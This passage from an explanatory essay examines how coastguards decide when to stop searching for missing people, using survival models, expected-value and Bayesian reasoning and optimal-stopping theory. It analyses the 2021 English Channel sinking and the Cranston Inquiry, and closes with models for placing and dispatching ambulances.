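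These omissions make PSDA's estimate too long for many victims. Overestimating is the safer error when deciding when to stop searching, but it is less safe when deciding where to go first. In the opening example, a coordinator who believed the swimmer could last two days might send the helicopter to the raft first, and the swimmer could die overnight.

Xu and colleagues tested the program on ten people whose height and weight they knew, and in each case the prediction was close to the observed survival time or longer. This offers some reassurance that PSDA will not predict death too early. But a program that always predicted 120 hours would also have passed for anyone who survived less than that, so the test does little to show how precise the estimates are.

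Tipton's colleagues at the University of Portsmouth instead took a statistical approach, fitting equations to data from 1,593 accidents in British waters. This produced a survival function, a curve that gives the probability of survival at each point in time. Unlike PSDA, their model includes whether the person wore a flotation device. It also includes age, clothing, water temperature and whether the accident happened near the coast. After adding American data, the team still advised against using the model in water warmer than 14 °C or for more than 14 hours.

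Tipton describes being able to tell a search controller that nobody in the database survived beyond 14 hours in similar conditions. That is useful evidence, but a database of survivors contains only people whom someone found. If coastguards usually stop searching after a certain time, the database will contain few longer survival times, even if some people were still alive when the search ended. A stopping rule based on such data could therefore seem correct only because searches ended too early to find evidence against it.

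Turner and colleagues ran into a related problem when they proposed an upper limit for people in the water. They started from 501 survivors, picked the longest survival times across the range of water temperatures, fitted a curve to twelve of them and added a safety margin. With T as the water temperature in degrees Celsius, the limit is

hours = 5.75 × e^(0.1T)

| Water temperature | Proposed limit |
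|---|---|
| 5 °C | 9 hours |
| 10 °C | 16 hours |
| 15 °C | 26 hours |
| 20 °C | 42 hours |
| 25 °C | 70 hours |

One of the twelve was Rob Hewitt, a New Zealand diver who survived for 75 hours in water of 16 °C. At that temperature, the formula gives a survival limit of 28 hours, which passed almost two days before his rescue. The team attributed his survival to his training, his attitude and a full wetsuit with hood and gloves. But they meant the limit to cover all kinds of clothing, and a coordinator who knows that the missing person is a diver in a wetsuit should not rely on it.

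### How planners treated the older model

Before PSDA, the Coast Guard used the Cold Exposure Survival Model, a Canadian program that treated the body as a single cylinder and could not predict survival beyond 36 hours. In 2008, Turner and colleagues interviewed staff at command centers in warm and cold regions about how they decided to suspend a search, which means ending the active search while the person is still missing. Most of the planners they interviewed did not trust the program.

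In warm regions, the program was nearly useless because its estimate was almost always "more than 36 hours". Some planners there followed the customs of local police and fire services, and one command center typically searched for three days. In cold regions, planners used the program's estimate but commonly added 50% or 100% to it, and then often searched until the following dusk. If someone fell overboard at noon and the program predicted 20 hours of survival, doubling the estimate would extend the search to 4 a.m. on the second night, and continuing until dusk would extend it to about 54 hours after the accident.

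These margins can be rational. A single survival time doesn't show how many people live longer, and planners may reasonably consider stopping too early a worse mistake than stopping too late. However, a margin on the survival time is a crude way to express that preference. It adds ten hours to a ten-hour estimate and thirty to a thirty-hour estimate, whether the next sortie has a good chance of success or almost none. If the program's designers have already chosen a cautious threshold, the planner may be adding a second margin.

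Press attention also prolonged searches. The Coast Guard generally didn't suspend a search until the media had moved on, and if a family got a prominent politician involved, it searched for another day. Staff told the researchers that these extra searches had not succeeded and were meant to show that the Coast Guard was doing everything it could. These are planners' recollections, and the interviews cannot establish how often searches were extended for these reasons. But if the accounts are accurate, the Coast Guard implicitly valued some missing people's lives more than others, based partly on whom their families knew.

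The planners also had a rough cutoff for ending a search, which was a POS of a few percent for the next sortie and sometimes less than 1%. This cutoff doesn't account for the chance of survival. For example, two searches might each have a POS of 1% for a $50,000 sortie. If the people in a raft would have a 90% chance of being alive when found, the sortie costs about $5.6 million per expected rescue of one person. If a swimmer would have only a 5% chance, it costs $100 million. A planner who stops both searches at the same POS therefore gives up on the raft much too early compared with the swimmer.

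Turner and colleagues proposed that the new program should draw survival curves for several scenarios, such as the best and worst cases. They would count it a success if planners stopped adding their own margins. The Coast Guard's search and rescue office objected to percentages on the survival axis, so the team proposed a scale running from "Good" through "Fair" and "Poor" to "Unlikely/Deceased". Planners also wanted a simple display that relatives could follow, hoping that families would then have fewer doubts about suspending a search. A verbal scale may be kinder to families, but someone still has to choose the probability at which "Poor" becomes "Unlikely/Deceased", and a coordinator cannot weigh "Poor" against the risk to a helicopter crew.

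### When another sortie is worth flying

In principle, a search should continue as long as the chance of a live rescue outweighs what the next sortie would cost:

q × V > C + D + L

Here, q is the chance that the sortie rescues the person alive, and V is the value placed on saving a life. C is the financial cost, D is the danger to the crew, and L is the loss of readiness for the next emergency. All the terms must be in the same unit, such as dollars or expected lives.

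An Australian lifesaving procedure, *Conclusion of SAR operations*, breaks down the first term. Before suspending a search, staff review how likely it is that anyone survived the initial incident, that they have survived since, that they were in the search area, and that the search would have found them. For a future sortie, q is the product of these four probabilities if each is conditional on the ones before it.

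Suppose the next search flight has a 10% chance of finding a missing swimmer, who would then have a 5% chance of being alive. The chance of a live rescue is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If each flight costs $50,000, 200 such flights would cost $10 million and save one person on average. A coastguard that refuses to fly only because of the cost therefore values a life at less than $10 million. In 2023, the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $13.2 million per life saved to judge whether safety measures were worth their cost, and the flight would be worthwhile by that standard.

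The risk to the crew and to other callers may be a stronger reason to stop than money. Suppose that in bad weather the flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash that kills a crew of four, an expected loss of 0.004 lives. Suppose also that there is a 4% chance of another emergency while the helicopter is away, and that its absence would reduce that caller's chance of survival by five percentage points, an expected loss of another 0.002 lives. The sortie would then save 0.005 lives and lose 0.006 on average, so the coordinator should not send it even if the fuel were free, and can decide this without putting a price on life.

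In good weather, the risk of a crash might be 1 in 100,000, so the crew is in almost no danger. The sortie then saves about 0.003 lives on balance, but at a cost of about $17 million per life instead of $10 million. Most of the increase comes from lost readiness, and this loss is smaller if a second helicopter and crew can take over. The U.S. Coast Guard's standard in 2008 was that every unit responsible for search and rescue should have a suitable boat or aircraft ready to leave within 30 minutes. A long search can make this standard harder to meet, and any resulting harm to a later caller will not appear in the record of the search.

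### How a failed search changes the chance of survival

A raft is easier to see than a swimmer, so a search that finds nothing makes it more likely that the missing people are in the water, and should lower the estimate of how long they will survive. Suppose a boat has sunk and its crew are equally likely to be in a raft or in the water. An aircraft searches the right area, with a probability of detection (POD) of 0.8 for the raft and 0.2 for people in the water. If it sees nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the crew are in the raft from 50% to 20%.

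If people in a raft have a 95% chance of being alive tomorrow and people in the water have 10%, the crew's overall chance of surviving until then has fallen from about 53% to 27%. The estimate falls because the failed search makes it more likely that they are in the water, not because their condition has changed. A coordinator who updates the map but keeps the old survival estimate will therefore be too optimistic.

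The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the same aircraft searches the same area again tomorrow, with the same PODs:

| | Raft | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the failed search | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Chance of finding them tomorrow | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Chance of finding them alive | 0.152 | 0.016 | 0.168 |

The coordinator should multiply the chance of detection by the chance of survival within each scenario, then add the results, which gives 0.168. Multiplying the total chance of finding the missing people, 0.32, by their average chance of survival, 0.27, gives only about 0.09, roughly half the correct figure. This is too low because the raft is both easier to see and safer to be in, so the people the aircraft can find are more likely than average to be alive. A coordinator who relies on the lower figure may end the search while it still has a reasonable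 chance of saving someone.

### Looking more than one sortie ahead

The inequality above compares the costs and benefits of one more sortie. Optimal-stopping theory, the mathematics of when to quit an uncertain process, shows that this comparison can end a search too soon. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1969) analyzes a searcher who pays for each look, receives a reward for finding the object, and may give up at any time. When deciding whether to look again, this searcher has to consider the value of later looks if the next one fails.

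For example, suppose a missing person is equally likely to be in any of ten areas and has a 4% chance of being alive. Each sortie costs $50,000, searches one area, and is certain to find the person if they are there. If a life is valued at $10 million, the first sortie is worth 0.10 × 0.04 × $10 million = $40,000, which is less than it costs, so a coordinator who looks only one step ahead will not launch it.

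But every failed sortie rules out an area, so the next sortie's chance of finding the person rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9, then 1 in 8. A coordinator who continues until the helicopter finds the person will need 5.5 sorties on average, at a cost of $275,000. The 4% chance that the whole search ends in a live rescue is worth $400,000, so the search is worthwhile even though the first sortie looks like a waste of money on its own.

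This reasoning assumes that the person's chance of survival stays constant. If it falls by a fifth with each sortie, the full search has only a 1.8% chance of a live rescue, worth about $180,000. That is less than the search costs, and no shorter version of the plan would be worth its cost either. At sea, survival chances usually fall over time, and drift spreads the possible locations over a larger area. Later sorties therefore tend to be worth less than earlier ones, and a rule based only on the next sortie will often give the right answer. The rule is more likely to be wrong for people in a well-stocked raft or a disabled boat, who may survive for many days.

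Weather can have the same effect. If fog reduces the POD to 0.1 today but should clear by morning, a poor result for today's sortie is a reason to wait rather than suspend the search. Suspension is also less final than stopping in Ross's model, because a coordinator who receives new information can resume the search.

### The criteria for suspension

International rules set out when a coastguard may stop, without giving any numbers. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Search Suspension & Termination* (2021), the guidance in force when a search in the English Channel ended too early that November, quotes two alternative grounds from the international search and rescue manual. Either more effort "cannot appreciably increase" the probability of finding any remaining survivors, or there is no longer a reasonable probability that the missing person is alive. (British coastguards call this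 termination and use "suspension" for a temporary halt.)

These two tests do not always give a clear answer in the hardest cases. In the earlier example, the 10% chance of finding the swimmer is arguably still appreciable, and some people would call a 5% chance of survival reasonable. The sortie looks doubtful only when the two are multiplied to give 1 in 200. Neither test covers cost or readiness, although the British guidance does include whether it is safe to go on among the things coordinators should consider. It also includes possible political involvement and adverse media interest. These may be there only as reasons to warn the press office, which is on the same list, but the guidance does not exclude publicity from the decision.

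The US criteria also rely heavily on judgment. According to Turner and colleagues, the Coast Guard manual in force in 2009 allowed suspension when further searching appeared futile. The mission coordinator was to consider whether the search had covered the right place for the right object, whether the starting position was certain, and whether the person could have survived both the accident and the time since. The 2022 edition required coordinators to take PSDA's estimate into account but added that it must not be the only reason for suspending a search. This was a sensible rule, given what PSDA leaves out and how much its estimate depends on the chosen threshold and cap.

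The February 2026 interim manual has replaced the 2022 edition, but the U.S. Coast Guard did not list the criteria for suspending a search among the main changes it announced. Shapiro wrote in May that another revision would follow later in the year.

NZSAR, New Zealand's search and rescue body, requires at least 24 hours between the start of the process for suspending a search and the suspension itself. Before a senior official can approve the suspension, a qualified person must review the operation and the coordinator must tell the family. Unlike a margin on the survival time, the delay gives someone time to notice a bad assumption before the search ends. But if crews keep flying during the delay, it costs money, puts them in danger and reduces their readiness.

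### People found alive after a search ended

Coastguards sometimes stop searching too early. Xu and colleagues write that the US Coast Guard has suspended searches for people who were still alive and were later rescued. Soundings, in an article defending the service, insists that it is "never giving up early". A decision to stop can be sound even when the search ends too early to save someone. A coordinator who stops when one more sortie has a 1 in 200 chance of a live rescue may have judged the case correctly, yet that extra sortie would save someone in about one of every 200 such cases.

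In April 2015, a container ship picked up Louis Jordan off the US coast, 66 days after he had set out in a small sailboat. The Coast Guard had ended its search in February. Amanda Eller got lost in a forest on Maui, Hawaii, in May 2019. The official search ended after three days, but volunteers carried on and found her alive on the 17th day. Jordan was aboard his boat and Eller was on land, so a limit on survival in the water would not have applied to either of them. In both cases, the official search had failed to find someone who could survive for weeks. Before suspending a search, a coordinator should therefore check the assumptions about location at least as carefully as the survival estimate.

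A model like PSDA is harder to build for land searches, because survival depends so much on whether the person is injured or has found water and shelter. Searchers therefore rely more on statistics from past cases. Annette Adams, Terri Schmidt, Craig Newgard and colleagues (2007), in *Search Is a Time-Critical Event*, analysed several years of searches in Oregon and found that about 99% of the survivors were found within 51 hours.

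That figure is the share of survivors who turn up within 51 hours, and the chance that someone still missing by then is alive can be much higher than 1%. Suppose that, out of 1,000 lost people, 950 survive and 50 die. If 99% of the survivors turn up within 51 hours, about 10 living people are still missing. If 15 of the dead are also still missing, then 10 of the 25 missing people, or 40%, are alive. These numbers are invented, but they show why the 99% figure alone cannot justify stopping a search. A coordinator needs to know how many of the people still missing at 51 hours eventually turned up alive, and even that number will be too low if searches tend to end around then.

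Coastguards can only learn from such cases if they collect them. The US Coast Guard's manual used to provide for case studies, including of people found after suspension. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 275/24* (2024) replaced that program with a new one for continuous improvement. A count of these cases would be more useful than individual stories of survival. If coordinators typically stop when they believe the chance of survival is 1%, and 5% of the people in those cases later turn up alive, their estimates are too pessimistic. The count would be a minimum, because some people are never found. In 2008, Xu and colleagues reported that about 750 of the nearly 3,000 Coast Guard searches each year involving people in the water or in survival craft ended without finding the victim.

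### Identified and statistical lives

Survival models cannot settle whether a stopping rule should value the missing person's life more than other lives. Suppose a final helicopter sortie costs $50,000 and would prevent 0.005 deaths on average, while the same money spent on lifejackets would prevent 0.01. Someone who counts every life equally would buy the lifejackets, but many people would still want the helicopter to fly. The missing swimmer is an identified person, whereas the lives saved by lifejackets are called statistical lives because nobody can know in advance whose they will be.

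The economist Thomas Schelling drew this contrast in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He observed that people will send money for an operation that would prolong one six-year-old girl's life, but hardly react when lower taxes let hospitals decline and slightly more patients die. The ethicist Albert Jonsen later called the urge to save identifiable people, whatever the cost, the "rule of rescue".

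Deborah Small and George Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested how little identification is needed to produce the effect. In one experiment, participants who had kept their money by chance could share it with someone who had lost theirs. They gave more when a draw had already picked the recipient than when the draw was still to come, although they knew nothing about the person in either case. This suggests that part of the preference for identified victims is a reaction to someone simply being singled out. It doesn't show that the preference is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the strength of the feeling as evidence of what is right.

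One argument for spending more on the missing person is that the risk is concentrated on them. Without a rescue, the swimmer will almost certainly die, while each of the thousands of people who might receive a lifejacket faces only a tiny risk. Some philosophers hold that a policy should be justifiable to each person affected, one at a time, and the swimmer has far more at stake than any single boater. But after many hours, another sortie offers the swimmer only a 1 in 200 chance of rescue. That is still more than a lifejacket offers any one boater, but the argument is most persuasive when a search is nearly certain to save someone who would otherwise die. It therefore supports launching a search more strongly than prolonging one.

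Another argument for continuing a search is that boaters, including the many who never need help, may value knowing before they go to sea that someone would look for them. Rescue crews may value this too, since they take risks for strangers and would expect the same in return. The planners whom Turner and colleagues interviewed summed up their attitude to suspending a search with the question "What if it was my child?" This is a good reason to have a dependable policy and to count reassurance among its benefits, but it does not justify unlimited searching, because the same boaters would also want money for lifejackets and a helicopter available when they called for help.

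The main counterargument is that statistical victims are just as real and also have families, and their lives seem to matter no less because nobody can name them in advance. The missing swimmer is a statistical victim too when a coastguard sets a general policy. If the coastguard refused one extra sortie in each of 750 suspended searches a year, and each sortie had a 1 in 200 chance of a live rescue, it would save $37.5 million and lose about four people a year. An official who considered $10 million per life too much to spend on lifejackets would have to explain why it was acceptable to spend that much on extra sorties.

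Another practical problem with comparing a sortie to lifejackets is that only those who set the budget can choose between them. A mission coordinator who cancels a flight cannot spend the savings on lifejackets, and much of the cost of a helicopter and its crew is the same whether it flies or not. The coordinator's realistic alternatives to flying are a rested crew, an available aircraft and perhaps some training hours.

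Norman Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, concludes that reasonable people can disagree about how much extra weight identified victims deserve, and that a fair process should settle it. For a coastguard, this would mean choosing the extra weight in advance and applying it to everyone. If it counted an identified life double, for instance, it would keep flying until the chance of a live rescue fell to 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 200. The arguments for extra weight don't support giving more of it to people whose families can reach a politician. They also give little reason to put the missing person ahead of the helicopter crew, whose names the coordinator also knows.

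## The English Channel search that ended too early

At 06:46 on 24 November 2021, British rescuers stopped looking for a sinking boat with at least 33 people aboard. They stopped because they believed they had already picked everyone up, not because they had weighed another sortie against its cost or decided that nobody could still be alive. But the people were in the sea, and some lived for several more hours.

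The Cranston Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry led by Sir Ross Cranston, concluded that the loss of life was avoidable. The mission coordinator worked from phone calls, spreadsheets and his own experience, and no optimizing aid misled anyone that night. A search planner is meant to prevent the errors he made in his reasoning, but it would have prevented only some of them.

### The night of 23 to 24 November

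The boat, an inflatable about eight metres long, left a beach near Dunkirk at about 21:00. At HM Coastguard's rescue centre in Dover, the search and rescue team consisted of one fully qualified coordinator and two trainees. Bad weather had grounded the aircraft that should have been counting boats in the strait, so the team depended on the French coastguard and callers for information.

At 01:06 the French passed on the position of a boat with 33 people aboard, including 13 women and eight children. Dover named it incident Charlie. At 01:48 the coordinator took a call from the boat that lasted about 20 minutes. Amid the shouting he heard little except that the boat was broken and had 40 people aboard, but he thought this might be a real emergency. At 02:27 the Coastguard broadcast a Mayday relay, a radio message that obliges ships to help if they reasonably can.

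The French warship Flamant was about 15 minutes away, and the British Border Force cutter Valiant about 40. Flamant did not respond. The Cranston Inquiry could not establish why, because French investigators were still examining the ship's conduct, but it found that many more people, possibly all, would have lived if Flamant had gone. The Dover coordinator pointed out to the French coastguard that Flamant was closest, but did not know that he could ask them to send it.

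Meanwhile, the calls described in the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation into the flooding and partial sinking* (2023) became more alarming. At about 02:40 the French told Dover that callers were reporting people in the water. At 03:06 a caller said the boat was sinking and half their body was in the water. At 03:12 another said they were in the water and "finished". Staff did not link either of the last two calls to Charlie or any other case. The investigators estimate that the occupants went into the sea between 03:12 and 03:33.

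Valiant reached the Mayday position at 03:24 and its crew saw nobody. Ten minutes later their thermal camera picked up two other boats. That morning the crew took 98 people off three boats, none of which was sinking. A coastguard helicopter, R163, began searching at 04:02 and landed at its base at 06:25. At 12:57 the Coastguard learned that a fishing boat had found bodies in French waters.

Rescuers recovered 27 bodies and two survivors, and four people are still missing. Mike Tipton, the physiologist whose survival research came up earlier, advised the inquiry. He thought most of the victims were probably still alive when Valiant arrived at 03:24. Some probably lived until about 07:00, and a smaller number until the early afternoon. Issa Mohamed Omar, one of the survivors, remembered about ten people being alive in the morning.

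Survival estimates would have justified searching past 06:46. In a 13 °C sea, the upper limit that Turner and colleagues proposed for the US Coast Guard is 21 hours, which would have run past midnight. According to the inquiry, HM Coastguard's own limit would have kept crews searching at least throughout 24 November.

### Why finding nothing proved so little

HM Coastguard did no formal search planning. The coordinator gave the helicopter crew an area around the Sandettie lightvessel and suggested two patterns, but left the crew to choose the track spacing. He also did not tell them that they might be looking for people in the water. The helicopter captain later told the inquiry that knowing this "does change things".

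The crew set out to find small boats and flew legs 0.7 nautical miles apart, the spacing the international manual recommends for boats of six to ten metres in the conditions that night. The manual recommends closer legs for a person in the water. The British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *SAC Basic Principles* (2021) similarly told planners to consider how well a unit can detect its target, particularly when visibility is limited.

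The detection formula given earlier shows how much the target matters. For parallel legs it can be written as

POD = 1 − e^(−W/S)

where W is the sweep width and S is the track spacing. Suppose the sweep width was 0.7 miles for a boat and 0.1 miles for a person. These figures are invented, but the inquiry found that the crew would probably not have seen people in the water without flying directly over them. With legs 0.7 miles apart, the probability of detection (POD) is 63% for the boat and only 13% for a person.

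Now suppose the coordinator believed that only one in ten callers who reported sinking was telling the truth. If people were in the water and in the search area, the helicopter had an 87% chance of missing them. If the callers had exaggerated, there was nobody to find. After the search, the probability that people were in the water should have been

0.1 × 0.87 / (0.1 × 0.87 + 0.9) = 0.088

Two hours of flying should therefore have lowered the coordinator's estimate only from 10% to about 9%. With 33 people at stake, 9% was much too high to stop searching. If 16 of them were still alive and a daylight sortie had a one in four chance of finding them, the sortie would save 0.36 lives on average (0.09 × 0.25 × 16), about 70 times as many as the 1 in 200 sortie in the previous section.

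In November 2021, many HM Coastguard staff believed, with some reason, that callers from small boats regularly exaggerated. The US Coast Guard's *Case Study of the 24 November 2021 UK Small Boat Incident* (2023), a peer review that HM Coastguard had asked for, calls such exaggeration very common. But staff can overestimate how often it happens, because when a caller reports sinking and the boat turns up afloat, they may count the call as an exaggeration even if the passengers have been bailing for an hour.

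The Cranston Inquiry found that when the crews saw no sinking boat and the calls stopped, the coordinator did not seriously consider that everyone might have gone into the water. But he should have expected the same if the boat had sunk, since the search was poor at finding people in the water and phones soon fail in the sea. The timing of the calls also suggested a sinking. The last incoming call that the Marine Accident Investigation Branch lists from a number linked to Charlie came at 03:12, and Valiant reached the boat that the coordinator took for Charlie at 05:21. If he was right, people who had been calling for help for almost three hours stopped calling two hours before any help arrived.

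### A boat in the right place

The first boat that Valiant reached was black and the second was light grey. Neither was Charlie. At 03:48 the coordinator suggested that the black boat was probably Charlie. He later matched it to a different case and concluded that Charlie was the grey boat, but he did not write this down or tell his colleagues, so the records still identified the black boat as Charlie. The day watch took over believing that the case was resolved.

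Neither boat fitted what the callers and the French coastguard had reported:

| | Charlie, as reported | Black boat | Grey boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aboard | 33, 35 or 40 | 35 | 31 |
| Women and children | 13 women, 8 children | 2 women, 13 minors | None |
| Condition | Broken down and sinking | Stopped, not taking on water | Under way |
| Calls to the authorities | Many | None, according to those aboard | None that anyone first admitted to |

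Search-planning software might have made the black boat look like a more convincing match for Charlie. The US Coast Guard reviewers later ran one such program, SAROPS, from Charlie's last reported position, using archived winds and currents. The black boat lay in the high-probability area, about 0.4 miles from the central line of drift, and the reviewers called the match reasonable.

A drift map shows where Charlie was likely to be, but the chance that a boat found there is Charlie also depends on how many other boats are nearby. The French had reported four boats in the same part of the strait, so each had a 25% chance of being Charlie before anyone considered its position. If Charlie had an 80% chance of drifting into the high-probability area, and each of the others had a 40% chance of being there because they were on similar routes, finding a boat in that area would raise the chance that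 it was Charlie from 25% to 40%.

The people on the black boat also said that they had not called the Coastguard. This is weak evidence, because migrants often deny having called. If people who had called would deny it half the time, and people who had not called would say so 90% of the time, the chance that the boat was Charlie falls back to 27%, even though it was in the right place.

### The vessels kept for the next day

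Only Valiant went to look for Charlie by sea. Lifeboats from the Royal National Lifeboat Institution (RNLI), the charity that runs most British lifeboats, were available and would have been better at rescuing people from the water, but the coordinator did not call one out because he expected a busy day. For the same reason, HM Coastguard and Border Force were reluctant to send more than one vessel. The inquiry called this concern understandable, but found that the Coastguard should have considered revisiting the decision once it knew that the four boats held more people than Valiant could carry.

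Nobody quantified the trade-off between sending help immediately and keeping lifeboats ready for the next day. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Charlie was really sinking, and that a lifeboat would in that case have saved ten more people. Launching it would have saved one life on average. Keeping it in port would have been better only if its absence the next day would have led to more than one death on average, for example if there was more than a 10% chance that ten other people would die without it. The expected loss could have been that high on a day with many crossings. But a lifeboat launched at 3 a.m. may be back by morning, even if its crew needs rest or replacement, so launching it would have only partly reduced readiness for the next day.

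Because there was only one vessel, other rescues also took time away from the search. From 03:48 Valiant's crew spent much of their time taking people off boats that were in no immediate danger of sinking. After the helicopter arrived, they went to the boats it had found instead of searching for Charlie.

HM Coastguard made the opposite choice with the helicopter. It had no backup plan for a cancelled surveillance flight, so R163 spent its flying hours on surveillance in the dark and was unavailable for rescue work in the morning, when its crew could have seen much more. A Border Force drone was flying from 07:29, and another coastguard helicopter and a surveillance plane from mid-morning, but nobody sent them to look for Charlie because staff thought its passengers were safe. In the afternoon, R163's crew easily spotted bodies from the air.

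### What a search plan would have changed

Formal planning would have required the coordinator to specify what the helicopter was looking for. If he had treated a boat and people in the water as separate scenarios, the plan would have shown a low probability of detection for the people, which he could have weighed against his impression that the area was clear.

It could also have shown the crew where to fly search legs closer together. The inquiry says that the wide spacing made the crew less likely to pass directly over anyone, but this depends on how well they knew where to look. On the figures above, flying legs 0.1 miles apart would raise the POD for a person from 13% to 63%, but in the same flying time the helicopter could cover only a seventh of the area. If the people were equally likely to be anywhere in the full area, the probability of success (POS) would fall from 13% to 9%. The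 closer legs are better only if there is more than a 21% chance that the people are in that seventh. A drift calculation from Charlie's last position might have identified such an area. Without that calculation, the crew had little reason to concentrate on any one spot.

However, any program would have started from the Coastguard's records, and these were badly wrong. Staff opened a new incident for each call unless they could immediately match it to an earlier one. By the end of the day they had opened 99 incidents, but Border Force counted only 27 boats. They had logged Charlie as at least five of these incidents, named Alpha, Bravo, Charlie, Foxtrot and India. HM Coastguard's *Small Boat Review*, a draft internal report, says that in conventional rescues the information usually comes from a single source aboard the vessel. In the Channel, several people might call from one boat and give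 different accounts, often on phones that gave the Coastguard neither a number nor a position.

Some of the errors would have carried over into a search plan. A phone aboard Charlie sent a new position at 02:21, but nobody entered it in the system until 03:28. Soon after the Mayday relay, a French spreadsheet listed Charlie as resolved, and the coordinator had to tell Border Force that it was not. British staff later made the same mistake and nobody corrected it, so the records showed the people from Charlie as already aboard a cutter. A planner relying on those records could not have recommended a search for them.

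How staff close a case may therefore matter as much as how they plan a search. The US Coast Guard reviewers recommended closing a case only when the distress is known to be over, for example because rescuers have positively identified the caller. Otherwise, the coordinator should suspend the search after someone more senior has reviewed it. The Coast Guard reviewers admitted that suspension would probably have stopped this search too, but it would have made someone recheck the evidence for the match and kept crews alert for new information. Anyone who asked about the women and children during that check would have seen that the grey boat carried none.

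### Recommendations and the government's response

The Cranston Inquiry made 18 recommendations. One was that HM Coastguard should examine whether it uses the most appropriate model of survival in cold water, and more consistently collect the facts such a model needs. The inquiry also recommended using technology to match duplicate reports, regularly checking that there are enough staff and vessels, and training staff not to assume that callers exaggerate. It asked rescue services to adopt a triage procedure for large numbers of people in the water.

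In July 2026, the Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026), an interim response, accepted all 15 operational recommendations. It deferred its reply to the other three, which concern legislation, outside inspection and who should run the rescue vessels. According to the department, Dover gained 24 staff by May 2022 and now has a team leader on every watch who deals only with small boats. Staff give each caller a unique identifier and check it against the boats as crews rescue them. If the Coastguard had done this in 2021, the missing callers would have been a reason to keep Charlie open. The department is still looking for software that could match duplicate reports.

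HM Coastguard reviewed its survival model and decided that it was already using the most appropriate one, because the model follows international guidance. That is weak support, since the guidance may need to change. The same response describes a project, led by the US Coast Guard and built around PSDA, to find out whether there is enough evidence to update it. HM Coastguard has given this project British data on people who spent time in the water. A better model may help in other searches, but it would have made little difference to Charlie, because nobody was using a survival estimate to decide when to stop.

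### The US decision to stop assuming distress

Two days before the inquiry reported, the US Coast Guard dropped its default presumption of distress. Its officers now judge which of the three phases in the international rules applies: uncertainty if someone's safety is in doubt, alert if there is apprehension about it, and distress if there is reasonable certainty of grave and imminent danger.

The U.S. Coast Guard gives two main reasons for the change: an alert's seriousness should not be judged by its form alone, and local commanders and coordinators should make the decision because they can judge all the circumstances. Shapiro describes the change as a move from reactive procedures to deliberate risk management. Neither source gives figures for the false alarms under the old rule or the real emergencies officers might miss under the new one.

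The Channel case somewhat supports the American reasoning. British practice was to put every small boat in UK waters in the distress phase, and Charlie was in that phase from 01:43. This did not protect the people aboard, partly because the other boats were in the same phase, so crews could not use it to decide which boat to reach first. Nor did it stop staff from privately discounting what callers said. An officer who has to choose a phase for each case at least makes that judgment openly, and a supervisor can question it.

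The case also shows how such an evaluation can go wrong. The Dover coordinator was exhausted, could barely hear the callers, and had learned to doubt them. A presumption of distress requires an officer who knows almost nothing about a call to treat it as serious. Without it, the officer may take that lack of information as a reason to choose a lower emergency phase.

In 2023, the US Coast Guard reviewers advised HM Coastguard to treat every distress alert as genuine until officers determined otherwise. They suggested placing each small boat in the distress phase at first and downgrading it only when there was enough evidence under written criteria. Downgrading would free crews for the most urgent cases, but missing information would no longer lower a caller's priority.

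Another difficulty with the phases is that "reasonable certainty" depends on how likely the danger is, while the case for launching also depends on how many people may die. Suppose a launch costs $50,000, a life is valued at $10 million, and a rescue raises each person's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Leaving aside readiness and the risk to the crew, a launch for one person is worthwhile if the alert has at least a 1% chance of being real. For 33 people, a 0.03% chance is enough. An officer who correctly believes that 95% of such calls are exaggerated could therefore still be wrong not to send help.

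## Placing and dispatching ambulances

Ambulance services usually learn the patient's location from the caller. Their problem is getting there in time, and much of that depends on where planners stationed the ambulances before the call. Dispatchers then choose which one to send.

### Coverage

Most planning models aim for coverage, the share of calls that ambulances can reach within a set time. Suppose a service can afford q bases and has a list of possible sites. Let d_i be the number of calls from place i. Let x_j be 1 if the planner opens a base at site j and 0 if not, and let a_ij be 1 if an ambulance from site j can reach place i within the limit. The program then looks for the sites that

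maximize Σ d_i × y_i, subject to y_i ≤ Σ a_ij × x_j and Σ x_j ≤ q

where y_i is 1 if the plan covers place i and 0 if not. The first constraint says that a place counts as covered only if at least one open base can reach it in time. Church and ReVelle published this model in 1974, and ordinary software can solve it for a whole city in about a second.

The model assumes that every base always has an ambulance ready. In practice, ambulances are busy 30% to 70% of the time, according to Erkut, Ingolfsson and Erdoğan (2007), in *Ambulance Location for Maximum Survival*. Daskin's later version allows for this. If each ambulance is busy a fraction p of the time, independently of the others, and k_i ambulances can reach place i within the limit, the chance that at least one of them is free is 1 − p^(k_i). With a fixed number of ambulances to distribute, the planner's aim becomes

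maximize Σ d_i × (1 − p^(k_i))

If ambulances are busy 40% of the time, the chance that at least one is free is 60% for a place with one ambulance in reach, 84% with two and 94% with three. Accounting for this can change where the ambulances should go. Suppose a service has two ambulances and two towns too far apart to help each other, with 80% of calls coming from the larger town. The basic model puts one ambulance in each town, because everyone is then within reach of one. Daskin's version puts both in the larger town, which covers 0.8 × 84% = 67% of calls, compared with 60% for one in each.

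Even this figure may be too high. On an icy morning, all the ambulances in a town tend to be busy at once, so a second one adds less than the formula predicts.

### Replacing the time limit with a survival curve

Both versions treat the time limit as a hard cutoff. If the limit is eight minutes, a patient reached in one minute counts the same as one reached in 7 minutes and 59 seconds, while a patient reached in 8 minutes and 1 second does not count at all.

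Erkut and colleagues regard coverage as a proxy for the number of patients who survive, and propose maximizing that number directly:

maximize Σ d_i × s(t_i)

Here t_i is the response time from the nearest open base to place i, and s is a survival function. One such function, which De Maio and colleagues estimated from cardiac arrests in Ontario, is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.679 + 0.262t))

with t in minutes. It gives a 34% chance of survival if the ambulance arrives immediately, 6% after 8 minutes and 4% after 10. Arriving after one minute instead of two adds 5 percentage points, while arriving after eight instead of nine adds only 1.3.

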